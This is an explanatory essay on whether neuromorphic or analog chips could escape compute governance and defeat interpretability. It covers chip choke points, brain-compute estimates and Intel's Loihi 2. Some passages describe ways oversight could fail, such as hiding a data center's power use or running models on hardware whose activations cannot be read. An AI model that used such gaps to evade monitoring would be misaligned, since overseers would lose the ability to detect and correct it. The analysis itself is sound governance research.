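# Would neuromorphic or analog hardware undermine compute governance and interpretability?

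## How chips are used to govern AI, and how brain-inspired and analog chips differ

Compute governance means steering or monitoring AI development through the chips and data centers it needs. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and several laws place duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Interpretability research works out what a neural network computes by reading and altering the numbers inside it. Both fields depend on the hardware that AI uses now. Advanced AI needs digital chips in very large numbers, few firms can make those chips, and whoever controls a chip can copy a model's numbers from it exactly.

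Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout or signalling. Analog hardware computes with physical quantities, such as voltages and currents, instead of digits. Either might let someone build capable AI from parts that current rules do not count, or run it in a form that current tools cannot read. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says China is likely to invest in neuromorphic computing because US export controls on it are weak or absent. The paper discusses the technology in only one sentence and gives no figures for what it can do.

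### Why chips are a handle for policy

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. They compare computing power, or "compute", with the data, algorithms and skilled people a developer also needs. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms once they are published, but a chip is a physical object in one place, and while one user occupies it another cannot. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rate it high on all four properties and no other input high on any.

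Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Amazon's cloud division had announced a machine with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Outsiders can now estimate the size of such sites quite closely. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to put a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. But satellite images don't show what the computers are doing, and most large data centers hold general-purpose machines. An owner might also hide a data center, and CSIS suggests that aluminum smelters or industrial parks near large dams could mask its power consumption.

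Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can decide who uses it and, as a last resort, unplug it. No one has that power over an algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a specified number of operations per second, memory capacity, and speed of links to other chips, so lawmakers can write rules as numbers. Some rules apply to the hardware. The US export rule, for example, scores a chip by its peak arithmetic rate and the length of the numbers it handles. Other rules apply to the model and use the total computation that went into training it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two numbers. Regulators can use either figure to check the other. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so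 if a developer keeps 100,000 of them busy 40% of the time for 90 days, the run uses about 3×10^26 FLOP. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can therefore work out whether it could have trained a model that required a given amount of computation.

These properties let a government see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues limit the term "AI chips" to high-end chips for data centers. They concede that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of computation, biases their analysis towards finding that compute matters. They also list progress in hardware among the developments that could weaken the approach, and they recommend that governments periodically revisit the list of controlled technologies.

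A chip could lack one of the four properties and still have the others. A machine that did the work of a data center on a few kilowatts would be hard to detect. One that performed no discrete operations would be hard to quantify, and one that an older factory could make would not depend on a concentrated supply chain. Excludability would remain in each case, since any machine can be locked up or switched off, but an authority could deny people access only if it knew where the machine was.

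### Choke points and the scale of training in 2026

Three parts of the supply chain have very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML alone sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. According to the think tank MacroPolo, only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea run foundries (contract chip factories) that can mass-produce chips at 5 nanometres and below. (The nanometre figure now names a technology generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip.) High-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, although the Chinese firm CXMT has begun to produce it.

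Some of these choke points hold better than others. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's several hundred older lithography machines to print millions of high-end logic dies (single pieces of silicon) in 2026. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power that year. Both can be true because, according to Epoch, the scarce part is memory, not logic. Huawei's main chip of early 2026 probably uses slower memory for this reason. China's own lithography industry has helped little so far. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) put its output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and reported that a Chinese EUV prototype had yet to make a chip. In October 2026, Jo found in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the gap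 was still large after new announcements from China.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that chips are not a permanent choke point, since smugglers move them through third countries and developers find algorithms that need less computation. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. The article accepts that export controls do limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, and the distribution of chips supports this. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The choke points therefore restrict access to computing power, though imperfectly. A chip design that needed neither high-bandwidth memory nor a leading-edge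 factory would avoid the most restrictive ones.

Any such design has a lot to catch up with. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have almost certainly followed. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have reached 2.5×10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

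### Why moving data costs energy

An ordinary AI chip keeps the model's weights, the numbers set during training, in stacks of memory at the edge of the package, and multiplies and adds on a separate logic die. Every weight has to travel along a wire to the logic die before the chip can use it. To send a bit, the chip charges or discharges the wire, which takes more energy the longer the wire is. The wires inside an arithmetic unit are micrometres long, while the route to memory is millimetres or more, so fetching a number can easily take more energy than multiplying it.

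Moving data from memory also takes time. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. Suppose the chip runs a language model for one user, with weights of one byte each. To produce the next piece of text, the chip must read every weight, and it uses each for one multiplication and one addition. Reading 4 trillion weights a second therefore allows 8 trillion operations a second, which is 0.8% of what the arithmetic circuits could do, and they sit idle the rest of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight for several users every time it reads it. In this simple case, it would take about 125 users to keep the chip fully occupied. This is why high-bandwidth memory matters so much to chipmakers, and most brain-inspired and analog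 designs aim to reduce the same inefficiency.

### Spikes, local memory and analog arithmetic

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the word "neuromorphic". In the 1980s he built analog circuits that behaved like neurons and synapses, the connections between neurons. The field has since widened to include digital chips, sensors and new materials, as Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues describe in *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*. The word therefore now covers three design choices that people often confuse, and an engineer can adopt any of them without the others.

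The units of a spiking neural network send brief all-or-nothing pulses over time, while the units of an ordinary network pass on continuous values. A silent unit sends no signal to process, so if only 5% of units fire at a given moment, a suitable chip can skip the weights that belong to the other 95%. But spiking is a property of the model, and any ordinary processor can simulate it, usually without saving that computation.

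To place memory next to computation, the designer divides the chip into many small blocks and gives each its own memory, so that weights travel a short distance or none. This changes the chip's layout, but the numbers can remain digital. Memory on the logic die takes up area, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

A digital chip stores a weight as a string of bits, whereas an analog chip may store it as the conductance of a device, which is how easily the device lets current through. Applying a voltage across the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a grid of these devices can multiply and sum numbers in the same place the weights are stored. The result is only as exact as the devices are, and it is subject to noise.

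The machines and models in later sections combine these choices in different ways.

| Machine or model | Spikes | Memory beside or inside the arithmetic | Analog arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU running an ordinary model | No | No | No |
| SpikingBrain, a language model on GPUs | Yes | No | No |
| Intel's Loihi 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM's NorthPole | No | Yes | No |
| Analog in-memory chips | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
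| BrainScaleS, a German research system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These design choices affect compute governance and interpretability differently. Using spikes alone doesn't change the supply chain, since the model still runs on GPUs, but it may cause problems for interpretability tools that expect continuous values. Local memory can remove the need for high-bandwidth memory while leaving every number readable. Analog arithmetic could complicate both governance and interpretability, because there may be no digital operations to count and no exact weights to copy.

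### How a spiking neuron works

A nerve cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Gebregiorgis and colleagues give the usual figures: about −70 millivolts at rest and a threshold near −55, beyond which the voltage shoots up to about +40 and the cell sends a pulse down its fiber. Below the threshold nothing goes out, and the voltage drifts back to rest. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, the most common simplification, keeps the drift and the threshold and drops the chemistry:

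τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

V is the membrane voltage, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a time constant that sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron emits a spike and V returns to its resting value. This model is a special case of the spike response model, which Gebregiorgis and colleagues use as their starting point.

Programmers use a version in steps. Set the resting value to 0 and the threshold to 1, and let the neuron keep 90% of its voltage from one step to the next:

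V(new) = 0.9 × V(old) + input

With a steady input of 0.3, the voltage is 0.300 after one step, 0.570 after two and 0.813 after three. At the fourth step it passes the threshold at 1.032, so the neuron fires and resets to 0. With a steady input of 0.09, the neuron would never fire, because the leak would balance the input once the voltage reached 0.9, which is below the threshold.

The threshold makes training difficult. Standard methods adjust each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. In the example, raising the input from 0.300 to 0.301 does not change when the neuron first fires, because any steady input between about 0.291 and 0.369 produces a first spike at step four. Within that range the output and the error stay the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the training method no information. At the edges of the range,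 the spike jumps to another step and the gradient does not exist, so the method gets a meaningless value.

Surrogate gradients get round this by using one function to run the network and another to train it. When the network runs forwards, each neuron fires or stays silent as before. When the training method works backwards from the error, it replaces the threshold with a smooth slope. One common choice for the steepness of that slope is 1/(1 + k|V − θ|)², where k sets how sharp it is. With k at 10, the four voltages in the example give about 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.58. The method therefore attributes more of the error to a neuron's incoming weights when its voltage was closer to the threshold. The result is not the true gradient of the spiking network, but it usually points in a useful direction, and researchers have trained deep spiking networks with it. The method must store every neuron's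 voltage at every step and then work back through them all, which suits GPUs far better than most neuromorphic chips. This matters for governance because a spiking network may well be trained on ordinary hardware even if it later runs on a neuromorphic chip.

### What interpretability tools need

Interpretability researchers need to read a network's weights, which define what it does, and record its activations, the values its units take while processing an input. One common tool, the probe, is a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the input from the activations alone. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a larger set of features that people can name more easily, and it may need billions of recorded values to do so. On a GPU, weights and activations are numbers in memory, so a few lines of code can save them. Researchers could not use either tool on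 a chip that keeps its activations as passing currents and has no circuit for measuring most of them, even if the chip's owner cooperated.

Reading a network's activations reveals correlations, but a researcher has to intervene to find causes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen activation with the value it took on another input, and reruns the rest to see whether the answer changes. This requires write access to the activation. It also requires repeatable results, because otherwise the hardware might have caused the change. If a patch shifts the output by 0.02 on average, and identical runs on a noisy chip vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Averaging about 50 pairs of runs would then reduce the uncertainty to 0.01, half the size of the effect. A search through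 a large model may test many thousands of patches, and each would need about 50 pairs. GPU results also vary slightly with the order in which the GPU adds numbers, but programmers can remove this variation when it matters.

### Four questions for each case

No single weakness settles whether a machine undermines compute governance. A chip that escapes every export rule but cannot run a capable model changes little, and neither does a powerful one that only TSMC can make. Readability is a separate matter, since a machine can be fully covered by the rules and still be opaque. The same four questions therefore apply to every case:

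- What can the system do today, and how far is that from frontier AI on GPUs?
- Who could manufacture it, and would they need EUV lithography, a leading-edge foundry or high-bandwidth memory?
- Do existing rules cover it, either through a chip's specifications or through the computation spent on training?
- Can a researcher read its weights, record and change its activations, and get the same result twice, on the machine itself or only on a digital copy, meaning a simulation of it on an ordinary computer?

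## The human brain as evidence that little hardware could be enough

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a light bulb. *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, September 2026) uses this comparison to explain why engineers build neuromorphic chips. Riaz expects the chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them, in jobs such as powering cameras and sensors.

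Some writers on AI safety draw a much stronger conclusion from the same figure. They argue that because the brain is a physical object, it must be physically possible to run general intelligence on 20 watts. If engineers learned to do this, a capable AI would not need a data center, and an authority that looks for large buildings with heavy power use would not find it.

### Bostrom and Byrnes on brain-like AI

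In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points to the brain as a working example of general intelligence, from which programmers might borrow a few basic principles. He uses "neuromorphic AI" to mean a system that takes elements from biology without copying it in detail. The term describes the AI's design rather than its hardware, so such a system could run on a GPU. He considers it a bad route to human-level AI because developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built, like a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. He would prefer a mathematical approach that let developers prove theorems about how the system will behave.

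Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds two related worries, which Katja Grace summarizes in the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*. People who try to copy a whole brain in software may produce neuromorphic AI on the way. Better hardware also lets developers substitute brute force for understanding and gives small projects, which may take less care over safety, a better chance against large ones.

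In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a largely uniform learning algorithm that repeats the same small unit about 100 million times. The design for a brain also has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each). Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack.

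Byrnes expects that once someone finds the right algorithm, one gaming GPU will be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train one from scratch. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do so. He thinks knowing where the giant data centers are and what code they run would help governments only marginally.

### Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation

Whether one GPU could be enough depends on how much computation it takes to match a brain. Carlsmith (2020) investigated this for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. This need not be the minimum, because a more efficient design than the brain's might need fewer.

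*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his own report, gives most weight to a method that counts the brain's signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons. He guesses that learning fits within this range too, though he is less sure of that, and that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, add little.

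Another method estimates the brain's computation from a task that software can already do. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 operations per image, and people recognize about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Using numbers he calls "very made-up", Carlsmith supposes that this task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity and that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation. This gives an estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Similar calculations based on the retina range far more widely, from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

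Physics sets a looser limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a computer running on 20 watts could erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. If each operation erased at least one bit, the computer could do at most 7×10^21 FLOP/s. But a brain might compute in ways that erase very few bits, and Carlsmith does not regard the limit as certain. He also mentions two estimates based on how fast the brain moves information, one of 10^14 FLOP/s or less and one of 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but he did not check either.

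Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he sees a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. These are loose estimates. His background is in philosophy, and he acknowledges that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Criticism from both directions

Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that Carlsmith was too cautious. He thinks that modelling the brain neuron by neuron is wasteful, like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. The simulation takes orders of magnitude longer than multiplying the numbers directly. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. Programs that imitated it loosely ran well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation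 struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz machine.

Byrnes would therefore cut the estimate by a large factor, perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify the size of the cut. He treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card is nearly that fast, and Byrnes gives 75% odds that a PC with this card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes developers already know how to build such an AI and have had a few years to make it efficient.

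Critics in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a GPU's peak speed is misleading because the card reaches it only on dense blocks of numbers. Each neuron connects to few others, so they argued that the card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. One critic put the true requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s on such hardware, and calculated that a model with 10^14 synapses would need to read about 10^14 bytes a second, 100 times a 4090's memory bandwidth.

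Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection. Seventeen H100s could do the arithmetic, but holding the 68 terabytes of weights would take about 960 data-center GPUs, costing perhaps $50 million with the surrounding equipment.

Byrnes replies that a brain holds far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first estimated 10 gigabytes or less, which an RTX 4090 graphics card could read 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card's 24 gigabytes of memory could not hold 100 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his odds roughly the same.

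If the critics are right about memory, neuromorphic chips with local memory would have a real advantage over GPUs, because they are designed to remove the main obstacle. If Byrnes is right, the advantage would be small.

### Thirty years of learning, in FLOP

If the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 10^24 operations in 30 years (about 9.5×10^8 seconds). That is a tenth of the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One H100 can match the brain's rate at its peak, and a thousand H100s, busy 40% of the time, could do that many operations in four weeks. They would draw about 1.25 megawatts before cooling. Colossus 2 has 1,500 times their capacity.

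These results change greatly with the estimate of the brain's computation:

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | H100s, at peak speed | Power before cooling | FLOP over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 12.5 watts | 10^22 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 1.25 kilowatts | 10^24 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 125 kilowatts | 10^26 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 1.25 gigawatts | 10^30 |

The 30-year total passes the EU threshold once the brain's rate is above about 10^16 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range.

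If 10^15 is right, ordinary chips are already enough and special hardware would change little. A brain-like chip on 20 watts would save more than 98% of an H100's power, but many electric kettles draw more than an H100, so no inspector would notice either machine from its power use. Developers would still lack the algorithm, but they have long had the computation. One commenter on Byrnes's post puts the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at 3×10^23 FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the 30-year total. On this view, today's methods need far more computation than a person does to learn from experience.

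If the true figure is near 10^21, a single human-level system would need a million H100s, two-thirds of Colossus 2. A machine that did the same work on 20 watts could fit on a desk instead of in one of the world's largest data centers. The case that neuromorphic chips will undermine compute governance is therefore stronger if the brain does a lot of computation, while Byrnes's case depends on the brain doing little.

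Large clusters would still give their owners an advantage in Byrnes's scenario, since they could run a million or more such systems while a hobbyist ran one. Byrnes accepts that larger systems would be more capable. But he thinks one or a few human-level AIs could create and release a deadly pandemic, and he doubts that the owners of the large clusters would manage to prevent it.

### What the 20 watts include

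The 20-watt figure covers only the running of a fully developed brain. According to Richardson (2019), the brain uses about 20% of a resting adult's energy, so the total is about 100 watts when we include the body that feeds and cools it. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that at least half of the brain's energy goes to maintaining the voltage across neurons' membranes, which keeps them ready to fire. A machine might not need to use energy this way, so 20 watts isn't necessarily the minimum.

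Comparing one brain with a data center also exaggerates the difference, because a data center serves many people at once. An H100 that serves 100 users at a time uses about 12.5 watts per user, although a frontier model runs on many such chips together.

A developer could do without the brain's energy efficiency. Over 30 years, a brain at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. The thousand H100s would use about 825,000 kilowatt-hours to do the same number of operations, more than 150 times as much, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost only about $80,000. Byrnes similarly points out that a chip that needed 1,000 times the brain's power would use $2 of electricity an hour. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that GPUs would need about a kilowatt for each brain-sized AI. He considers this minor because human workers cost tens of thousands of times more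 than the energy they use.

### The cost of finding the design

A system that takes little compute to run can still have taken a huge amount to develop. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations per image. Training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

The 30-year total counts only computation after birth, when evolution had already shaped the brain's layout, ways of learning and drives. If developers had to repeat part of that process by simulating the lives of 10,000 people in each of 10,000 generations, they would need 10^8 lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP each, or 10^32 FLOP. That is 40,000 times the 2.5×10^27 FLOP that recent growth implies for the largest training run by July 2026. Evolution involved far more animals than this, most with much smaller brains. Engineers could skip much of evolution's work, such as developing an immune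 system, but nobody knows how much computation that would save.

Byrnes doubts that evolution contributed much that would be hard to reproduce. He thinks a small team could work out the necessary architecture and settings by trial and error, and the genome's small size gives this view some support. But a short design can still take a very long time to find, just as a short password can take many guesses. Byrnes himself says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without discovering how the cortex works, and that the dozens of theories about its layers conflict.

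The amount of computing the search takes matters for governance because only one group has to do the search before publishing a design that anyone can copy. If the search takes very large experiments, it has to happen in data centers that governments can find. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who try out small models and publish their results openly, and chip rules would not affect that work.

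He also expects language models to serve only as ordinary research tools in this work, like Google. If AI did most of the work instead, the search would depend partly on the large data centers that run the AI.

Researchers could inspect such an AI far more easily than a brain. They cannot copy a living brain's synaptic strengths or restart it from an earlier state, and Carlsmith notes that they cannot even reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs during live behavior. They could do all of this if the same algorithm ran on a GPU. The AI's developers might still not know why it worked, which was Bostrom's objection to neuromorphic AI.

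## Intel's Loihi 2 and the billion-neuron machines

Engineers have built machines that simulate a billion or more neurons on two or three kilowatts. The best documented is Hala Point, which Intel assembled from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It reached Sandia National Laboratories, a US government lab, in early 2024, according to the lab's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. Loihi 2 keeps every weight close to the circuits that use it, so it avoids the memory bottleneck that Byrnes's critics saw in GPUs. But the best-documented language model on these chips has only 370 million weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

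### How Loihi 2 works

Loihi 2 is a digital research chip that Intel announced in 2021. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes a chip with up to 128 neuron cores, six small conventional processors for setup and communication, and a network that connects them. Each core simulates up to 8,192 neurons and holds their weights in up to 128 kilobytes of its own memory. The chip has no external memory.

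The chip works in time steps. For example, a neuron might send a spike with the value 3 to a core, where it connects to one neuron with a weight of 5 and another with a weight of −2.

1. The core looks up the sender's weights, multiplies each by 3, and adds 15 to the first neuron's running total and −6 to the second's. It does no such work for neurons that stayed silent.
2. In the next time step, each neuron runs a short program that takes its total, updates its internal state and decides whether to fire.
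3. If a neuron fires, its core sends a message to every core where that neuron has connections.

*Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) explains that a core adds up new spikes while its neurons process the totals from the previous step. All cores must finish a step before any can start the next. Intel puts the shortest possible step at under 200 nanoseconds.

Users write the neuron's program from simple instructions such as add, multiply and compare, and can make it a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron or something quite different. The first Loihi sent only on-or-off pulses, but a Loihi 2 spike can carry a whole number. Intel uses these spikes in "sigma-delta" networks, whose neurons calculate ordinary activations but send only significant changes in them. If an activation starts at 40 and then goes to 41, 41 and 60, the neuron might send 40, stay silent for two steps,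 and then send 20.

Reading weights takes time even when they are stored in local memory. If 1,000 neurons each send a spike to the same 1,000 neurons, the chip must apply a million weights but update only 1,000 receiving neurons. For large layers of this kind, *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) found that reading weights from memory took most of the time in each step.

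Because Loihi 2 is digital, its owner can read the weights exactly. One of the neuron instructions sends a neuron's values to a conventional processor, so researchers can also record activity. Results should be easier to repeat than on a GPU, since the chip adds whole numbers and the order of addition does not affect the sum. If the chip learns while it runs, however, researchers have to save the weights at a known moment to study them.

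### What Hala Point's figures measure

Intel (2024) says Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses and a maximum power draw of 2,600 watts. Intel claims it can run conventional deep networks at up to 20 quadrillion operations a second, and at more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt. An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. It draws 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so it does 1.6 trillion operations a second per watt.

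According to a footnote to Intel's announcement, the efficiency test used a network with 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each, and Intel fed it random noise. Intel had removed nine-tenths of the weights, and only a tenth of the neurons were active at a time, so the network needed about a hundredth of the multiplications that a full network would.

The headline figure seems to include operations that the machine skipped. Intel also reports that Hala Point processes 380 trillion synapses a second. At two operations each, that is 7.6×10^14 operations a second, less than half of what one H100 can do. The headline figure equals ten H100s. Skipping unnecessary work saves energy, but the test used random noise, which has no right answers, so it could not show whether a useful network would still work after so much pruning.

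Even on the headline figure, it would take 150,000 Hala Points, with 173 million Loihi 2 chips, to match Colossus 2.

### Why neuron counts do not measure capability

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, though it adds that the machine is not intended for modelling brains. A neuron on Loihi 2 is a small program and a few stored numbers. A network's abilities depend far more on its weights and training than on its neuron count.

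Hala Point has little room for weights. With 128 kilobytes on each of its 140,544 cores, it has about 18 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 18 billion eight-bit weights. One H100 has 80 gigabytes, more than four times as much. Hala Point can reach 128 billion synapses only if they average about one bit each. Even then, each of its neurons would average about 110 synapses, compared with at least 1,000 in a human brain. The network in Intel's efficiency test used about 30 million neurons, less than 3% of Hala Point's total.

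SpiNNaker2, a chip from research groups in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small Arm processors that run ordinary programs, so its neuron count depends on the software. Its vendor, Sparxity, was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026. The company says it has built 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). One system at a German supercomputing center has 656,640 processors (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*). At 152 per chip, that is 4,320 chips.

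Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey in August 2025. It has more than 2 billion neurons on 960 Darwin 3 chips and draws about 2,000 watts. The university said the machine had used a DeepSeek model to write text and solve mathematics problems. Darwin Monkey has more neurons than Hala Point but a similar total number of synapses, so it has fewer synapses per neuron, about 50.

| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Manufacturing process |
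|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Intel 4, with EUV |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | 22 nanometres, no EUV |
| SpiNNaker2 system at Jülich | 4,320 | Depends on software | Depends on software | 22 nanometres, no EUV |

### A language model on 24 chips

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model that members of the team had already trained. Most language models compare each new token (a word or part of one) with all the earlier ones, which takes more work as the text gets longer. This model instead keeps a fixed set of numbers and updates them with each token:

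h(new) = f × h(old) + (1 − f) × c

Here h is a stored number, c is the new information, and f, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old value that the model keeps, much like the leaky neuron described earlier. Each weight matrix contains only zero, a fixed number and its negative, so the hardware can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero.

The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own Loihi 2 chip. They left out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which would bring the total to 31 chips. The 24 chips generated 41.5 tokens a second and used 405 millijoules per token, or about 17 watts. The paper's main text calls these figures estimates, but according to its appendix, the team measured them on the full 24-chip run. An earlier estimate based on one chip was 59 millijoules per token, about a seventh of what the team measured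 with all 24 chips connected.

The comparison was with two ordinary language models, with 400 million and 500 million weights, running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Their best results were 15.4 tokens a second and 719 millijoules per token. Loihi 2 was nearly three times as fast and used a little over half the energy. But the two chips ran different models, and the Jetson used 16-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights.

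Abreu and colleagues also ran their model on an H100, which generated only 13 tokens a second and used about 10 joules for each. This is a poor test of the hardware. At two bytes per weight, reading the whole model 13 times a second takes about 10 gigabytes a second, and an H100 can read more than 3,000, so the software or the small workload must have limited its speed. When the H100 processed a 16,000-token prompt all at once, it was 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy per token.

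The model is weak. It averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33% and the 500-million-weight rival scored 51.1%. The team measured the 39.8% on a GPU, with numbers rounded to suit Loihi 2, and found that the chip's behavior closely matched the GPU version. Researchers could therefore do most of their inspection of the model on a GPU.

### Training on the chip

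The language model learned nothing on Loihi 2. Intel's software lets developers train a network on ordinary processors and then load it onto the chip, and this is the usual route for deep networks. The chip does have circuits for learning, but they follow local rules, which use only information available at each connection. A simple rule has this form:

change in weight = learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity × third factor

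The third factor might be a reward or an error signal. Loihi 2 can give each receiving neuron its own signal, whereas the first Loihi relied on one broadcast to many neurons.

Backpropagation, the standard way to train deep networks, does not fit this pattern easily, because it works backwards from the error through every layer. In *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* (2024), Renner and colleagues ran it on the first Loihi without an outside computer. They used timed pulses to open and close paths between groups of neurons, sending signals forwards through the network and then errors back. The network learned to recognize handwritten digits with about 96% accuracy. It had 400 inputs, 400 hidden units and 10 outputs, or about 164,000 weights, less than a two-thousandth of the language model's total.

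In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025, revised October 2026), Hajizada, Rager and colleagues tested a simpler kind of learning. The system had to recognize 40 types of object in a robot's videos, learning from each frame once and in order. A pretrained network running on a GPU turned each frame into a list of features, which Loihi 2 compared with stored examples. The neuron with the closest match fired first and silenced the rest. If nothing matched well enough, or the answer was wrong, a spare neuron stored the frame's features as a new example.

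The team had designed a rule to adjust these examples gradually, but the version on the chip never changed an example after storing it. After 25 videos of each object, this version's accuracy was 0.8 percentage points below that of Replay, a method that rehearses saved examples, and 6.2 points below that of the best statistical method.

Each step of predicting and learning took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules on Loihi 2. Replay on a Jetson took 7.3 times as long and used 341 times as much energy. Loihi 2 therefore drew about 0.15 watts and the Jetson about 7, so most of the energy saving came from lower power rather than higher speed.

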